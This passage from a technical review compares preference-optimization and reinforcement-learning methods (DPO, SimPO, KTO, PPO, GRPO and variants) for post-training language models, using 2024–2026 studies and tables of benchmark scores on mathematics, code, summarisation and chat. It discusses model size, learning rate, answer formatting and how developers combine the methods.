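Finally, Llama 3.1 was a much stronger starting model for its task. It solved a third of the NuminaMath test problems on an average attempt, whereas the largest Code Llama solved 14.6% of the APPS problems within five attempts. A stronger model gives both correct and wrong answers on more problems, and online DPO learns from those problems. Meta's team tried only one starting model in its main comparison and did not test code, so its results can't show which of these differences mattered.

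Later results on code are mixed. The DPO-based recipe in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* that had worked on APPS added only 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark. *Afterburner* (2025), which trained models to write faster programs, reports a score of 57.0 for GRPO, 51.7 for DPO and 48.3 for supervised fine-tuning. DPO used fixed, ranked pairs, while GRPO used new programs generated by the model being trained, so the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the update rule from the effect of fresh answers.

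## 2025 and 2026: whether the ranking holds for other model sizes and settings

Most of the comparisons so far used one or two starting models. Later researchers varied model size, learning rate and task more widely, and found that changing any of these could change which method performed best.

### Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) carried out about 240 training runs on four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. All the methods used the same code for loading models, feeding in data and scoring answers, which removes the software differences that complicated some earlier comparisons. The models trained on problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and DPO's preference pairs came from the models' own answers. The main online method was SGRPO, a version of GRPO that generated four answers per prompt and had no KL penalty.

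The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. SimPO is the variant of DPO without a reference model.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, or about 118 problems, more than four times the standard error. At 0.5 billion, DPO led by 1.5 points, or 20 problems, which could easily be chance. Li suggests that the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote enough correct solutions for online training to build on. That would fit the Tsinghua programming results, where PPO did not beat the SFT model at the smallest size. But size may not be the only reason for the different result, because the smallest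 models answered without examples, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models first saw eight worked examples.

SGRPO's lead over DPO is fairly secure at this one size. A software bug initially fed in the training data in the same order regardless of the random seed. After fixing it, Li retrained the DPO model three times, and the average score fell from 51.2% to 49.1%. SGRPO would still lead by 6.8 points using the older figure.

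The study has no results for online methods at 3 and 7 billion parameters because each run needed two GPUs. Its most striking result, that SimPO goes from worst at the smaller sizes to best at 7 billion, therefore compares only offline methods. It provides no evidence about whether online training beats DPO in larger models.

SGRPO is also an imperfect substitute for PPO. Li's software includes PPO, but the study reports no PPO scores. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO using the same number of answers per batch, on control tasks, short mathematics problems and long tasks in a computer terminal. In some settings GRPO overtook PPO once the batch was large enough, but in others PPO was still ahead at the largest batch tested. Versions of GRPO can differ from each other even more. In Li's runs with 1.5 billion parameters, a version called GSPO, which works with the probability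 of a whole answer instead of single tokens, scored 39.6% after one pass through the data. Another version, CISPO, broke down and scored 5.2%, and DPO beat both.

### How answer formatting distorts the scores

The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7%, far below the 31.2% of a model half its size. The main scores use strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. Li also reports flexible scores, which accept the number elsewhere in the text, but these come from the runs before the fix to the data order.

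| Size | Method | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7% | 55.6% |
| 1.5B | DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% |
| 3B | Starting model | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B | DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B | DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B | SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 3 billion parameters, whether DPO appears to help depends on the scoring method. DPO raised the model's score by about 6 points under strict scoring but lowered it by 20 points under flexible scoring, where supervised fine-tuning lowered it almost as much. After training, the models formatted more of their answers correctly but got fewer of them right.

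The reversal at 7 billion parameters also depends on formatting. With flexible scoring, DPO is 4 points ahead of SimPO, which drops to fourth of the five methods. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, but still recommends SimPO for models of this size.

SGRPO's lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters is harder to explain by formatting. Flexible scoring slightly lowers DPO's score, so DPO was not losing many correct answers to bad formatting. Li gives no flexible score for SGRPO, so its lead under that scoring is unknown.

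### Short training, and a test on harder problems

The runs were short. Each made three passes of 400 small batches, and the listed settings imply one prompt per small batch and one update for every eight batches. Each run therefore used 1,200 prompts, fewer than the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and made 150 updates. In Meta's mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues could leave the generator unchanged for 100 updates without hurting performance, so outdated answers are unlikely to explain all of SGRPO's lead in runs this short.

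Li argues that this lead partly contradicts the claim in *It Takes Two* that GRPO and DPO are closely related. But their updates are nearly identical when DPO trains on fresh answers, and Li's main DPO runs were offline. Li also tested a variant labelled "online DPO", which scored 48.4%, about the same as ordinary DPO. Its runs took no longer than the offline ones, so it probably did not generate new answers during training.

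That variant was one of 19 that Li compared with standard DPO, training each five times. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. But differences of a few points were hard to detect, because the five standard DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The best variant, ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with learning from preferences, was 4.1 points ahead of standard DPO.

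To see whether the differences carried over to harder problems, Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, the set of 5,000 competition problems from which Math500 comes:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% |

KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, so it needs no pairs. The five MATH scores differ by at most 0.54 points, or 27 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods on MATH or to interpret SGRPO's fall from first place to fourth.

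These models had trained only on school mathematics, so their MATH scores measure how well that training transfers to harder problems. A lead of 8.9 points on GSM8K did not transfer at all. This is a reason for caution about PPO's lead in mathematics in Tulu 2.5, which came from GSM8K.

The scores do not show whether SGRPO and DPO would do equally well if they trained on competition problems. In experiments that did train on such problems, Meta found that offline DPO did worse than GRPO, and Xiong and colleagues found that iterative DPO did worse than PPO. Li also did not test programming, where PPO had its largest lead in 2024, so the study does not show whether that lead would hold for other models.

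### How much DPO depends on its learning rate

Li trained every method with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Using the same rate for every method can favour one over another, as tuning runs by a team at Seoul National University illustrate.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no earlier chat training. The model wrote eight solutions for each of about 12,000 MATH training problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. The team dropped problems where all eight solutions had the same mark. They then trained the model with DPO on the remaining solutions, using $\beta=0.1$ and 64 examples per batch, for up to three passes, stopping early if validation results got worse.

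The last column gives the average over seven mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to olympiad qualifying exams.

| DPO learning rate | GSM8K | Math500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.5% | 56.8% | 38.8% |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 75.6% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 75.7% | 58.5% | 39.2% |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 85.1% | 69.4% | 47.9% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 67.6% | 54.8% | 34.6% |

At the two lowest learning rates, DPO hardly changed the model. At $5\times10^{-6}$ the model gained 9 points, but at twice that rate it scored lower than before training. Random variation cannot explain differences this large, since three runs at the best rate averaged 47.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8. Varying $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.3 changed the average by only 3 points.

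The same tuning runs included a simple offline method that doesn't use paired responses and makes correct answers more probable and wrong ones less probable. This method beat DPO by 4.6 points at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but DPO led by 1.6 points at $5\times10^{-6}$, so testing both methods only at the lower rate would have given the wrong ranking.

DPO barely learned here at the learning rates that the two 2024 studies used, but at least one of those rates may have suited its own setting. Ivison and colleagues tried $5\times10^{-6}$ in their pilot runs and preferred $5\times10^{-7}$. Their model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, most of their data was not mathematics, and other models had written the answers.

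The number of updates matters too. Because the Adam algorithm rescales gradients, the learning rate roughly limits how far each parameter can move in one update. The Tulu 2.5 run made three passes through 60,908 pairs in batches of 32, or about 5,700 updates. Even at half of Li's learning rate, it could therefore move each parameter about 19 times as far in total as Li's run could, ignoring changes in the rate during training.

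The results are most relevant to the Tsinghua programming runs. The choice of learning rate can shift a score by 13 points, so it could matter as much as PPO's average lead over DPO on APPS. But Code Llama got worse as DPO training went on in those runs, so the learning rate that was too low for Qwen3 may have been too high for Code Llama.

### Why wrong solutions can damage correct ones

Oh and colleagues also investigated why offline training can make models worse at mathematics. As with programs, a correct solution and a wrong one often share most of their text, so making the wrong one less likely can also make the correct one less likely. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, HH-RLHF and film reviews, and compared the updates from chosen and rejected answers. These updates conflicted much more strongly in mathematics than in the other two. In mathematics, the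 rejected answers also produced larger gradients, so they could dominate the combined update. The same conflict could help explain why DPO did so much worse on programming than on chat in the Tsinghua experiments.

The team's remedy, Future Policy Approximation, estimates how training will change the model and reduces the weight of wrong answers that are about to become improbable. It averaged 50.9% over three runs on the seven mathematics benchmarks, against 47.0% for DPO. On the same two GPUs, it reached 73% on Math500 in about 3 hours, including an hour to generate the answers, while DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, took about 17 hours to reach a similar score. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that a more careful loss can make up for older answers.

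Ordinary offline DPO also worked on programming in these experiments. The team trained the models on problems from APPS and another collection, TACO, and measured the share solved on the first attempt:

| Model | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.1% | 34.3% | 11.5% |
| After DPO | 60.2% | 38.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 47.1% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| After DPO | 48.9% | 19.1% | 10.3% |

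DPO improved both models on all three benchmarks, whereas it had made Code Llama worse in 2024. The newer experiments used different models, trained each model on programs it had written, and chose the learning rate through a search. They did not test an online method on programming, so they do not show whether PPO would have improved the models more.

### A benchmark of 17 algorithms on summaries and chat

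In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared PPO, DPO and about 15 other methods in more than 3,500 training runs on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With each algorithm, they used the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings. The models summarised Reddit posts and answered prompts from HH-RLHF, and a reward model of the same size scored the results.

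The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's. The smaller judge has 2 billion parameters and the larger one 7 billion.

| Method | Summaries, smaller judge | Summaries, larger judge | HH-RLHF, smaller judge | HH-RLHF, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66% | 69% | 64% | 69% |

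DPO beat PPO on both tasks, by 8 to 11 points. In the larger judge's rankings, DPO tied for second and PPO came tenth on summaries, while on HH-RLHF DPO tied for first and PPO tied for sixth. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 5 points. A lead of 10 or 11 points is probably real, but small differences among the top methods are not meaningful.

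This version of DPO was online and collected new preferences during training, so both methods learned from fresh answers. DPO still performed better, which counts against PPO's update rule being inherently better, at least for a small model on these tasks.

The result may partly reflect how the team tuned PPO. They varied its learning rate, KL penalty strength and sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. They did not vary the batch size, which had a large effect on PPO in the Tsinghua programming runs. In *MA-RLHF*, a modified PPO did beat DPO with a Gemma model of the same size.

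Another weakness is the judge, whose accuracy Spangher and colleagues put at 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a model whose answers were always better would win only about 70% of the time, so GRPO's 75% win rate on summaries is surprisingly high. Chance could explain it, but the judge may also share some of the reward model's biases. The team saw some models earn high rewards even as their output became repetitive, and one summary was a single word fragment repeated throughout.

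On every task, the best DPO runs used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the lowest value in the stated search. The best rate for Qwen3 in mathematics was 50 times higher.

### How developers now combine the methods

Recent open reports mostly use online reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and DPO or a learned reward model for qualities such as helpfulness. The order of the stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute, places DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a Swiss project, puts it after reinforcement learning. For DPO, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model used only online pairs, while the 70-billion-parameter model began with offline pairs and then moved to online ones. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026)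 reports that the offline pairs came from 24 models.

Other developers leave DPO out. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from Amazon, follows supervised fine-tuning with seven stages of reinforcement learning. The last stage uses GRPO with a learned reward model to improve open-ended answers. The developers chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own answers. They took the prompts from HH-RLHF but ignored its preference labels. The model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to a variant of GRPO, with a program checking every answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, notes that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and for agents that carry out tasks. In these recipes, GRPO and its variants have largely taken the place PPO held in the 2024 comparisons.

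Offline DPO on other models' answers is still used, however. For part of Olmo 3's preference data, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 200,000 preference pairs and then, with a variant of GRPO, on about 105,000 prompts.
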